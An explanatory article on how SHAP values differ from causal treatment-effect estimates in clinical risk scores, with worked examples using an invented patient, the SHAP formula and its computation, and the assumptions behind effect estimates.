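# SHAP values and causal effect estimates as explanations of clinical risk scores, and whether clinicians can interpret them

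## What a risk score tells a clinician, and what an explanation could add

A clinical risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient has a disease, or will suffer an outcome such as a heart attack within a stated period. Medicine has long used such scores, and some are simple enough to calculate by hand. Others come from machine-learning models that are too complex to understand by inspection, so developers often provide an explanation with the score.

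SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values divide one patient's predicted risk among the model's inputs. Causal effect estimates indicate how much a treatment would change the outcome of patients like this one. Both can appear on a screen as a few familiar medical terms with a number beside each, but a clinician who mistakes one for the other may stop a drug that the patient needs.

### How records become a recommendation

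General practitioners in England use a score called QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) built the score from the records of 7.89 million patients at 981 general practices. None of these patients had cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription at the start. The researchers fitted separate Cox models for men and women. These models relate patients' characteristics to how soon an event happens, and they gave two equations that turn a new patient's details into a probability. The researchers checked the equations on a further 2.67 million patients from 328 other practices.

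Each input to such a model, such as the patient's age or a prescription, is called a feature. Newer methods replace the single equation with a more complex model, often hundreds of small decision trees, but they also use data from past patients whose outcomes are known.

Many models add up the features in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. In *Prediction of Residual Disease in Unresectable Head and Neck Squamous Cell Carcinoma*, for example, a patient whose features add up to −0.1161 has a 47.1% probability of cancer remaining after treatment. The same change in log-odds can change the risk by different amounts, depending on where the patient starts. Adding 0.5 raises a 10% risk to about 15.5%, but a 50% risk to about 62%. A reader who mistakes log-odds for percentage points will therefore get the size of every contribution wrong.

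A predicted probability becomes a recommendation only when someone sets a threshold. NICE, which advises the health service in England, tells clinicians in its guideline *Cardiovascular disease* (2023) to offer the statin atorvastatin at a QRISK3 score of 10% or more. Its threshold for referring patients with suspected cancer is 3%, which *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) used in an experiment with fictitious patients. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) describe a pneumonia model whose developers meant hospitals to admit patients at high risk of death and treat the rest at home.

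Choosing a risk threshold is a judgement about consequences, as *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* argues, and no single threshold suits every setting. A clinic that refers patients at a 3% risk of cancer is in effect willing to refer about 32 people without cancer to find one who has it (0.97 divided by 0.03), whereas at a 10% threshold the number is nine. Researchers can then calculate a model's net benefit, which *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* describes as weighing better patient outcomes against harms and costs at the chosen threshold.

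The 10% threshold alone does not determine whether a patient should take a statin. NICE says the decision should follow a discussion with the patient, and it tells clinicians not to rule out a statin below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for taking one or the score may be too low. It also lists people whose risk the tools may underestimate, including those who have recently stopped smoking. Clinicians can therefore use their judgement on both sides of the threshold, and an explanation of the score might inform it.

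### Three questions about one patient

Mrs Ellis, an invented patient, is 61, does not smoke, has high blood pressure but takes no medicine for it, and has a prescription for insulin. A model with four features (age, smoking, high blood pressure and insulin prescription) puts her probability of developing kidney disease within five years at 30%. The average prediction for the hospital's patients is 12%, and the hospital refers anyone at 20% or above to a kidney specialist. These figures are also invented. The four features come from a simulation in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what explanations of such predictions can and cannot support.

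Her doctor might ask what made the score high, how the score would change if one of the inputs were different, or what would lower her actual risk of kidney disease. These questions are easy to confuse in conversation, but each needs a different calculation.

SHAP addresses the question of what made the score high. It compares the patient with a baseline, which is a reference patient or group, such as the average patient on the ward. Mrs Ellis's prediction is 18 percentage points above the baseline prediction. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide those 18 points among her four features, and the shares add up to exactly 18.

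The answer depends on the baseline. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that the "average" patient in a data set may not resemble a typical clinical case. The cancer experiment in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* used a healthy man or a healthy woman as the baseline. If the baseline group for Mrs Ellis consisted only of people on insulin, the most common version of SHAP would give her prescription a value of zero, even though neither she nor the model had changed. A chart that omits its baseline therefore doesn't show what the patient is being compared with.

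**How would the score move if an input changed?** One can find out by changing that input, leaving the others alone and running the model again. SHAP values do not necessarily give the answer, though it is easy to read them that way. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor looking at a heart-disease prediction for a 43-year-old whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. Because patients aged 53 have a value of about zero, the doctor naturally concludes that the same patient would score higher if he were ten years older.

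That can be false. In one of their examples, the SHAP values for age rise across similar patients, yet the prediction falls when the researchers increase one patient's age and hold everything else fixed. This can happen because changing age may also change the SHAP values of other features. Chest pain on exertion, for example, might count for more in a model at some ages than at others. The shortcut is safe only when each feature's contribution to the prediction doesn't depend on the other features.

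**What would lower the patient's real risk?** This question is about the patient rather than the model. The doctor wants to know how Mrs Ellis's kidneys would fare if she took a blood pressure drug, compared with if she did not. Only one of these will happen, so nobody can observe the difference in her directly. The nearest available substitute is an effect estimate, which gives the average difference in outcome with and without the treatment among patients who share her recorded characteristics.

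The change in a risk score when one input is altered can look like an estimate of a treatment's effect. Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from PREDICT, a set of equations for cardiovascular risk built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes medication to lower her blood pressure, the equations give a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the figure to 8%, but this is not a reason to stop her medication. The likely explanation is that people on the medication had a history of high blood pressure that the equations did not include, and that this history both led to the prescription and raised their risk.

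König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe a model that screens hospital visitors for Covid by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops can improve the prediction without treating the infection. Software that recommends ways to get a better result from a model can have the same problem, because existing methods typically aim only at changing the prediction, according to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026).

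### Why a feature can raise the score without causing the disease

Epidemiologists have a name for the problem with the tablets, and readers of risk scores need to know about two related patterns.

A *confounder* causes both the outcome and a feature or treatment. Diabetes is a confounder of insulin and kidney damage, because it leads doctors to prescribe insulin and also damages the kidneys. A *mediator* lies on the path between a cause and its effect. Blood pressure is a mediator between smoking and kidney damage, because smoking raises blood pressure, which in turn harms the kidneys. A *collider* is an effect of two things. A hospital stay is a collider of old age and kidney disease, because each makes a stay more likely.

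Carriero and colleagues built all three patterns into an artificial population so that they knew the true causes. They trained a model to diagnose kidney disease in hospital patients, then computed SHAP values for it. The model was good by the usual standards. In 100,000 new simulated patients, its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often the disease occurred, and it ranked a patient with the disease above one without it about 80% of the time.

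Insulin ranked as the most important feature, although it had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. It was a proxy for diabetes, which was not an input to the model. Smoking was a cause of kidney disease but ranked last, because blood pressure already carried most of the same information. Older patients got lower predictions, even though age raised the risk in the simulated population as a whole, because the model was trained only on hospital patients. Older people are in hospital for many reasons, so younger patients there were more likely to have kidney disease.

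The SHAP values described the model correctly, and insulin use is a useful clue for finding patients to refer. High blood pressure was both an important feature and a true cause. But a clinician cannot tell from the chart which of the two bars is safe to act on. Treating Mrs Ellis's blood pressure may protect her kidneys, while stopping her insulin would not and would probably make her ill. The doctor has to know this already, which is easy for insulin but much harder for a model with hundreds of less familiar features.

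People also make this mistake without SHAP. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a study of over 17 million adults in the United Kingdom that found a lower hazard of death from Covid-19 among current smokers, in a model that also included respiratory disease. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so including this mediator can hide part of the harm that smoking does. The study's researchers warned against a causal reading, but policy-makers made one anyway, and France came close to leaving smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

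The same caution applies to the score itself. The pneumonia model mentioned above gave patients with asthma a low risk of death because hospitals had been treating them intensively. Sending them home because of that score would have removed the care that made their risk low. QRISK3 has a milder form of this problem. Its developers ignored statins that patients began during the follow-up, so a low score may partly reflect later treatment. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) states that neither the parameters nor the predictions of models built in the usual ways have a causal interpretation. *From algorithms to action* (2022) points out that a model can predict very well in new patients and still be of unknown value for choosing a treatment.

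### Who reads the explanation, and how to tell whether it works

The doctors, nurses and other clinical staff, such as pharmacists, who use risk scores know a great deal about disease, but most have no training in data science. They want explanations for practical reasons. *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) notes that clinicians must be able to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* adds that clinicians still face the legal consequences of a wrong decision even when a model contributed to it, so they have reason to ask how far to trust a given output.

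Medical knowledge helps with this, but it also lets clinicians find a plausible story for almost any chart. In CHAI's example, a system flags a patient for sepsis and the explanation lists low blood pressure first. The explanation shows only that the model used this feature, but a clinician will readily think that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure, which may well be true. CHAI expects clinicians to cope with the distinction between prediction and cause once they know about it, because they are used to nuance. This expectation is reasonable but needs testing.

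Studies can most easily measure whether clinicians like an explanation, but a clinician can rate a chart as clear and still misread it. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), clinicians looked at three anonymised cases each and rated SHAP summary charts 4.5 out of 5 for visual clarity and clinical usefulness, against 3.1 for a rival method called LIME. The same clinicians also saw statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%", which is worded like a treatment effect. If the figure comes from changing an input and running the model again, it shows only how the model's output changes, and clearer wording makes the statement more likely to mislead.

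Understanding needs a different test. Objective comprehension is measured by whether people correctly answer questions about what an explanation means, not by whether they feel they have understood it. They might be asked, for example, whether Mrs Ellis's SHAP value for insulin shows that insulin is harming her, or what group the chart compares her with. Comprehension is also relevant to the EU's AI Act. As Günther and colleagues explain, the Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their professional users to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

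Understanding an explanation may not lead a clinician to a better decision. Mrs Ellis's doctor may read every bar correctly and refer her exactly as before, because her 30% score was already above the referral threshold. The explanation would help if, say, another patient's insulin prescription had been entered in her record by mistake, because a doctor who saw insulin at the top of the chart could catch the error. But the chart might equally make a wrong score look well founded and lead the doctor to follow it. Researchers call this over-reliance, and they can detect it only by giving clinicians some cases in which the model is wrong.

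## How SHAP values are computed for one patient

Mrs Ellis's prediction is 18 percentage points above the baseline, and SHAP divides those points among her four features. The arithmetic is easier to follow in an invented model with two features, high blood pressure and an insulin prescription. This model predicts a five-year risk of kidney disease of 10% for a patient with neither feature, 16% for a patient with high blood pressure only, 20% for a patient with insulin only and 40% for a patient with both. If the baseline is a patient with neither feature, SHAP divides 30 percentage points between the two features of a patient with both.

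### An average over every order

SHAP starts with a baseline patient and replaces the baseline feature values with the real patient's values one at a time. It credits each feature with the resulting change in the model's output. This credit depends on the order of replacement, and no order is more justified than another, so SHAP averages each feature's credit over all possible orders.

| Order | Points for blood pressure | Points for insulin |
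|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 40 − 16 = 24 |
| Insulin first | 40 − 20 = 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 13 | 17 |

The two SHAP values add up to 30, as they should. But if someone changes the blood pressure entry to "normal" and leaves the insulin entry alone, the model's output falls from 40% to 20%. The model change for a feature is how far the output moves when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. For blood pressure it is 20 points, which is larger than the SHAP value of 13.

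An interaction between the two features causes the gap. High blood pressure alone adds 6 points to the baseline and insulin alone adds 10. The patient is 30 points above the baseline, so the other 14 points appear only when both features are present. SHAP gives half of these to each feature, which again gives 6 + 7 = 13 for high blood pressure and 10 + 7 = 17 for insulin. Taking away high blood pressure removes its own 6 points and all 14 points of the interaction, including the 7 that SHAP credited to insulin.

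A standard SHAP chart shows only the 13 and the 17, and readers can't work out the 6, the 10 and the 14 from them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) proposed SHAP interaction values, which report the parts separately.

### The formula and its properties

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players wins by cooperating. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the company knows its profit for every possible group of employees, it can work out how much each employee adds to each group and pay them a weighted average of those amounts. In a risk score, the features correspond to the employees and the model's output to the profit.

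The formula for the value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S is any set of features that leaves out *i*. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features have been revealed. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.

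The right-hand bracket is what feature *i* adds once the features in S are in place. The left-hand bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature *i*. Mrs Ellis's four features have 24 possible orders. Insulin comes first in six of them, so what it adds on its own has a weight of one quarter. Two orders start with blood pressure and then insulin, since age and smoking can follow in either order, so what insulin adds to blood pressure alone has a weight of one twelfth. With only two features, every weight is a half.

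Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, set out:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the output with every feature revealed minus the output with none.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- *Null player*: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
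- *Additivity*: the values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each model.

Additivity is useful because many risk models add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, so software can compute SHAP values for each tree separately and add the results.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, after other researchers had already applied Shapley's formula to predictions. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. They proved that only Shapley's numbers satisfy three conditions. First, the starting value and the numbers must add up to the prediction. Second, a missing feature must get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its number must not fall.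 This third condition is called consistency.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee use a small example to show how a method can break the consistency condition. In their first model, a patient with fever and cough scores 80 and everyone else scores 0, with an average of 20. The second model is the same but adds 10 for a cough. An older method, which credits features only in the order in which the tree tests them, gives cough 40 points in the first model and 25 in the second, even though cough raises the score more in the second. The SHAP value for cough rises from 30 to 35.

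They also showed the first model to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. This suggests that people who can see the whole model find the rule for sharing an interaction fair. A clinician has to interpret a finished SHAP chart, which the participants did not have to do.

### What to put in place of an unrevealed feature

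Shapley's proof determines how to divide the points once v(S) is known for every set, but the software must first compute v(S). Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills in a value for each unrevealed feature. If there is a single baseline patient, it uses that patient's values. If there is a group of patients, called the background data, there are two common ways to choose the values.

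Interventional SHAP draws values for the unrevealed features from all the background patients, whatever the revealed features are. Conditional SHAP draws them only from patients who share the revealed features. The two versions give the same SHAP values when the features are independent, but can differ when features are correlated, as high blood pressure and insulin prescriptions often are.

Suppose a model ignores blood pressure and predicts a 40% risk for patients on insulin and a 10% risk for everyone else. Among 100 background patients, 30 have high blood pressure and take insulin, 10 have only high blood pressure, 10 only take insulin, and 50 have neither feature. The average prediction is 22%, so for a patient with both features, SHAP divides the 18 percentage points between 22% and 40% among the two features.

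Interventional SHAP gives all 18 points to insulin, because changing the blood pressure entry never changes the output. In conditional SHAP, revealing high blood pressure first raises the probability that the patient takes insulin, because 30 of the 40 background patients with high blood pressure take it. The expected output rises from 22% to 32.5%, so blood pressure gets 10.5 points. If insulin is revealed first, blood pressure gets none. Averaging the two orders gives blood pressure 5.25 points, even though the model does not use it, and leaves 12.75 for insulin.

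In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Conditional SHAP attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, which was not in the model but is correlated with features that were, while interventional SHAP attributed none of it to body mass index.

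*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional SHAP for almost every purpose because they think conditional SHAP treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional SHAP for managing risk because the interventional version runs the model on combinations of features that do not occur in real data. For example, it might combine a male patient's sex with another patient's pregnancy. No such patient was in the training data, so the model's output could be almost anything, but it still counts towards the SHAP values.

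Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on what the reader wants to know. In one test, they set loan applicants' features to the average one at a time, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. In another, they used gene data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a model that tends to pick only a few genes from each correlated group, the conditional ranking found more of the 40. A doctor who wants to know how a model used Mrs Ellis's record is in a position closer to the loan applicant's, so interventional SHAP would be more useful.

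The name "interventional" can mislead clinicians, who use "intervention" to mean a treatment. Chen, Covert and colleagues explain that the intervention changes the numbers that go into the model, not what those numbers represent in the world. They call this version "marginal" SHAP to avoid the ambiguity.

### How software avoids going through every set

The formula uses the model's output for every subset of the features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Four features have 16 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) used 333 features, whose number of subsets has 101 digits, to predict which kidney patients would reach the last stage of the disease.

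A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, needs no special algorithm. A feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. For example, if a model adds 0.05 to the log-odds for each year of age, a patient ten years older than average has a SHAP value of 0.5 for age.

Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP, which works for any model. It computes the model's output for many sets of revealed features, then uses a weighted regression to find the simple sum that best fits those outputs. The sum has a starting value and one number for each revealed feature.

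In the two-feature example, the sum must match the 10% and the 40% exactly, so the starting value is 10 and the two SHAP values must add up to 30. The regression then fits the other two outputs, 16% for blood pressure only and 20% for insulin only, as closely as it can. The best fit uses 13 for blood pressure and 17 for insulin, which gives 23% and 27%. Each is 7 points too high, which is half the interaction.

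With more features, the regression gives extra weight to very small and very large sets. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with the correct weights, a regression that includes every set produces the exact SHAP values. In practice the software uses a random sample of sets, so the values can change slightly between runs. KernelSHAP usually fills in the unrevealed features as if they were unrelated to the revealed ones, which makes the result interventional.

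TreeSHAP is faster but works only for models made of decision trees. A tree sends each patient through a series of tests, such as whether their blood pressure is above 140, until they reach a leaf, an endpoint that gives a prediction. TreeSHAP follows all the sets of features down the tree at the same time. At each test, it takes the patient's branch for sets where the tested feature is revealed, and for the other sets it takes both branches, weighted by how many training patients went each way. It tracks what share of the sets of each size reaches each leaf, which is enough to compute the Shapley average without listing the sets.

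For M features and T trees with at most L leaves and D levels, TreeSHAP's running time grows in proportion to T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2ᴹ. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report that TreeSHAP can explain a prediction from 1,000 trees, each ten levels deep, with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. The 2019 paper estimates that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions for its kidney data set, and more than three years to compute the interaction values.

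TreeSHAP gives the same values every time for the same model and settings, but the values depend on the settings. By default, the 2019 version weighted the branches as described above, which the developers treated as a form of conditional SHAP. Users could choose to treat the features as independent instead. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the most widely used SHAP packages now compute the interventional version. Two teams can therefore use TreeSHAP on the same model and patient and publish different numbers, so charts should be labeled with the version used.

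### Baselines and units change the numbers

The SHAP values of 13 and 17 depend on comparing the patient with someone who has neither feature. The table shows the interventional SHAP values for the same patient, model and 40% prediction under different baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline prediction | Blood pressure | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% | 13 | 17 |
| Insulin only | 20% | 20 | 0 |
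| High blood pressure only | 16% | 0 | 24 |
| Half with neither, half with insulin only | 15% | 16.5 | 8.5 |

The last row is the average of the first two. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional SHAP values computed against a background group are always the average of the values computed against each of its members. So a hospital that adds many diabetic patients to its background data will usually get smaller SHAP values for insulin, even if it doesn't change the model.

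A baseline of zero for every feature can be worse, because zero may mean different things in different data sets. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model in which being male lowers the output by 10. A male patient's SHAP value for sex is 0 if men are coded as 0, because he matches the baseline, but −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the model and the patient are equivalent. Using the average of each feature avoids this problem, but the baseline is then a person who is half male and half female.

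SHAP values also depend on the units of the model's output. The 10%, 16%, 20% and 40% in the example correspond to log-odds of −2.20, −1.66, −1.39 and −0.41. Averaging over the two orders on this scale gives SHAP values of 0.76 for blood pressure and 1.03 for insulin. The 0.76 has no single equivalent in percentage points, because the effect of a given change in log-odds on the risk depends on the starting risk.

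Whether two features interact can depend on the units. Suppose instead that high blood pressure doubles the odds and insulin triples them, so that the risk is 10% with neither, 18.2% with high blood pressure alone, 25% with insulin alone and 40% with both. On the log-odds scale, blood pressure adds 0.69 in either order, so its SHAP value equals the model change. In percentage points, it adds 8.2 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 11.6 and the model change is 15. With three or more features, their ranking can also differ between the two scales.

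### Reading a waterfall plot and a bee-swarm plot

A waterfall plot for one patient usually starts with the baseline prediction at the bottom and adds one bar per feature until it reaches the patient's prediction at the top. Red bars point right and raise the predicted risk, while blue bars point left and lower it. Mrs Ellis's plot might start at 12% and show −1 point for not smoking, +4 for age, +6 for high blood pressure and +9 for insulin, ending at 30%. The −1 is an average over all 24 orders, so it doesn't mean that being a non-smoker lowers her risk from 30% to 29%.

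Before looking at the bars, a reader should check the baseline, the units and whether the plot groups any features together. The units are easy to misread even on the probability scale. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* gives a waterfall plot for a heart patient in which chest pain type has a SHAP value of −0.15 and the slope of a segment on the heart tracing has +0.14. All the values sum to −0.19, which the guide describes as a predicted risk about 36% lower than average. Both figures are right, because the patient's predicted risk is 19 percentage points below a baseline of roughly 53%. But someone who takes the 36% as percentage points will think the difference is almost twice as large as it is.

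A bee-swarm plot shows many patients at once, with a row for each feature and a dot in each row for every patient. The dot's horizontal position is the patient's SHAP value for that feature, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is low or high, often on a scale from blue to red. Dots pile up where many patients have similar SHAP values. The feature with the largest average SHAP value, ignoring signs, goes in the top row.

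Lundberg, Erion and Lee made such a plot for a model that predicted deaths over 20 years among 9,932 people in the United States. Age was in the top row, and its dots changed smoothly from blue on the left to red on the right, so older people had higher SHAP values. Most of the dots for blood pressure were close to zero, with a long tail of red dots to the right for a minority of people with high readings.

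A feature in a low row of the plot may have little effect on most predictions but dominate the prediction for a patient in its tail, so a doctor thinking about one patient cannot use the group ranking in place of a waterfall plot. The same reading can also have different SHAP values in different people. In the mortality model, high blood pressure raised the prediction more for younger people than for older ones. A SHAP dependence plot shows this with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If people with the same blood pressure are spread out vertically, blood pressure interacts with at least one other feature in the model.

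### How uncertain a SHAP value is

A bar labelled +9 shows an estimate, and medical papers seldom report how uncertain it is. In *CLE-SH*, Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) examined 33 biomedical papers from one week in April 2024 that used SHAP with machine learning. Twenty-eight showed a SHAP summary plot, such as a bee-swarm. Only one applied statistics to the SHAP values, and it did not use those statistics to check the results. Most papers that left features off the plot kept an arbitrary number, such as 10, 15 or 20.

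Kim and colleagues wrote software to choose this number by testing whether adjacent features in the ranking have significantly different SHAP values. This is better than picking a round number. But the tests treat the SHAP values as fixed, so a significant difference doesn't show that a model trained on other patients would rank the features in the same order.

*φ-Table* (2025) lists several sources of variation in explanations, including the software's random draws, the choice of background patients and the fitted model. More computing time reduces the variation from random draws, and TreeSHAP removes it. Neither helps if the model learned how insulin relates to risk from a few dozen patients. *φ-Table* uses SHAP to select features, then fits a simpler regression to the model's outputs. The standard errors and confidence intervals it offers apply to that regression, not to a particular patient's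 SHAP values.

For tree models, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) tests how much the SHAP values would change if the training data had included a few more patients whose features and outcomes are unknown. Suppose 8 of the 20 training patients in a leaf had kidney disease, so the leaf predicts 40%. If two more patients had been in that leaf, the prediction could have been anywhere from 36% (8 of 22) to 45% (10 of 22). For a leaf with 800 cases among 2,000 patients, two more patients would make almost no difference. The method uses these ranges to compute an interval for each feature's SHAP value. The user chooses the number of extra patients, so the interval shows how sensitive the SHAP value is to added data, not where the true value lies with, say, 95% probability.

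Whitehouse and colleagues study how to estimate the average size of a feature's SHAP values, which determines its row in a bee-swarm plot. The obvious estimate is biased. For example, if a feature's true SHAP value is zero for everyone, random errors will make some estimates positive and others negative, but their average size will still be above zero, so a useless feature will appear to matter. The researchers derive a correction for such biases and prove that it allows valid confidence intervals in large samples. The SHAP values they study are those of the best possible prediction from the features, so the intervals describe how the features relate to the outcome in the population, not how one hospital's model reached its score.

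Intervals for individual patients are harder to get. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a method by Miftachov and colleagues that provides them, but it needs more data for the same precision and assumes that SHAP values change smoothly as the features change. Another approach, conformal inference, sets the width of an interval using the errors on a separate set of cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) describes a 2023 version that gives intervals for features, but its guarantee holds only on average across patients. Its 90% intervals could be right for 90% of all patients and still be wrong much more often for people on insulin. The 2026 method adapts its intervals to each patient's characteristics, but it applies to whole types of data, such as scans or written notes, so it would not give an interval for Mrs Ellis's insulin bar.

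## How a treatment effect is estimated for one patient

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a blood pressure drug needs to compare the patient's risk of kidney disease with and without the drug.

### Two potential outcomes

Statisticians define two potential outcomes for each patient. Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. If the outcome is kidney disease within five years, each is either 1 (disease) or 0 (no disease). The effect on this patient is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the treatment would prevent the disease, +1 if it would cause the disease, and 0 if it would make no difference.

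Nobody can observe this difference, because a patient either takes the drug over those five years or doesn't. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2025) illustrates this with a table of hypothetical patients. One is treated but would have been sick either way, and another is untreated but would have been healthy with treatment. The recorded outcome for both is sick. Collecting more patients doesn't solve this, because each new patient also has only one observed outcome.

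Averages are easier to estimate. If a trial assigns treatment at random, the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect. To get closer to one patient, researchers average only over people who share her features. The result is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

τ(x) = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x ]

X is the set of features recorded before the treatment decision, x is this patient's values for those features, and E is the average over everyone with those values. An effect estimate is an estimate of τ(x).

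The invented patient with high blood pressure and an insulin prescription had a predicted risk of 40%. If a blood pressure drug would lower the risk among such patients to 32%, τ(x) is −0.08, an 8-point reduction. Of 100 such patients, 40 would develop kidney disease without the drug and 32 with it. The drug might prevent eight cases and make no difference to the other 92 people, or it might prevent twelve cases and cause four. Both give the same average effect, so a clinician can't tell from the estimate what the drug would do for this particular woman.

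Some papers call τ(x) an "individual treatment effect", although it is an average over similar patients. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020) avoids the name because it already means Y(1) − Y(0) for one person. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) notes that when there are many features, a patient's combination of values is usually unique. The model then has to infer the average from people who resemble the patient in some ways but not others.

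An effect estimate needs context, much as a SHAP value needs a baseline. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) defines a causal effect by its intervention, comparator, outcome, target population, time horizon and effect measure. The 8 points in the example are the difference in the five-year risk of kidney disease between starting a blood pressure drug and not starting one, among people with high blood pressure and an insulin prescription. A reader needs to know the risk is over five years to judge whether 8 points is a lot.

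### The assumptions behind an effect estimate

Hospital records contain only the outcome that followed the treatment each patient actually had. Researchers can therefore compute only

E[ Y | T = 1, X = x ] − E[ Y | T = 0, X = x ]

where T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones. This is the average recorded outcome of treated patients minus that of untreated patients with the same features. It equals τ(x) only under four assumptions.

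*Consistency* means that a patient's recorded outcome is her potential outcome under the treatment on her record. It fails when one label covers several treatments. "On a blood pressure drug" may cover patients taking different drugs at different doses, as well as patients who collected the prescription but never took the tablets. The estimate then averages over this mixture, which a doctor could not prescribe to a patient.

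*No unmeasured confounding* means that, among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) points out that sicker patients tend to get more aggressive treatment. If the records don't capture how sick they were, a helpful drug can appear harmful. No statistical test can rule this out, because it would need the information that wasn't recorded. Someone who knows how doctors choose treatments has to judge whether the records contain their reasons.

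*Overlap* means that patients with these features had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Their probability of treatment, called the propensity score e(x), must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1. Sverdrup and colleagues imagine an emergency department that admits every suicidal patient with severe thought disturbance. Its records cannot be used to estimate how admission affects these patients, because none of them went home. Researchers can check the overlap assumption by looking for propensity scores close to 0 or 1.

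*No interference* means that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. This assumption fails if a patient learns coping skills in behavioural therapy and passes them on to an untreated patient in the same support group, an example Sverdrup and colleagues also give. The untreated patient improves, which makes the therapy look less effective than it is.

Random assignment deals with confounding and overlap, but interference or participants who skip their tablets can still cause problems in a trial. Machine learning still requires all four assumptions. When they hold, it can fit complicated patterns, but as Kosmidis and colleagues stress, it cannot make a comparison causal.

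### Multiplying untreated risk by a relative effect

The simplest method takes its causal information from trials. A risk model estimates the patient's risk without the treatment, p₀. Trials supply the relative risk, RR, which is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group. Then

risk with treatment = p₀ × RR

risk reduction = p₀ × (1 − RR)

Medical papers call p₀ the "baseline risk", which has nothing to do with the baseline of a SHAP explanation.

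Suppose trials of the blood pressure drug found a relative risk of 0.8 for kidney disease (this figure is also invented). The drug would then lower the patient's risk from 40% to 32%, a reduction of 8 percentage points. Dividing 1 by 0.08 gives 12.5, so doctors would need to treat about 13 such patients for five years to prevent one case. For a patient with high blood pressure but no insulin prescription, the drug would lower the risk from 16% to 12.8%, a reduction of 3.2 percentage points, so doctors would need to treat about 31 such patients to prevent one case.

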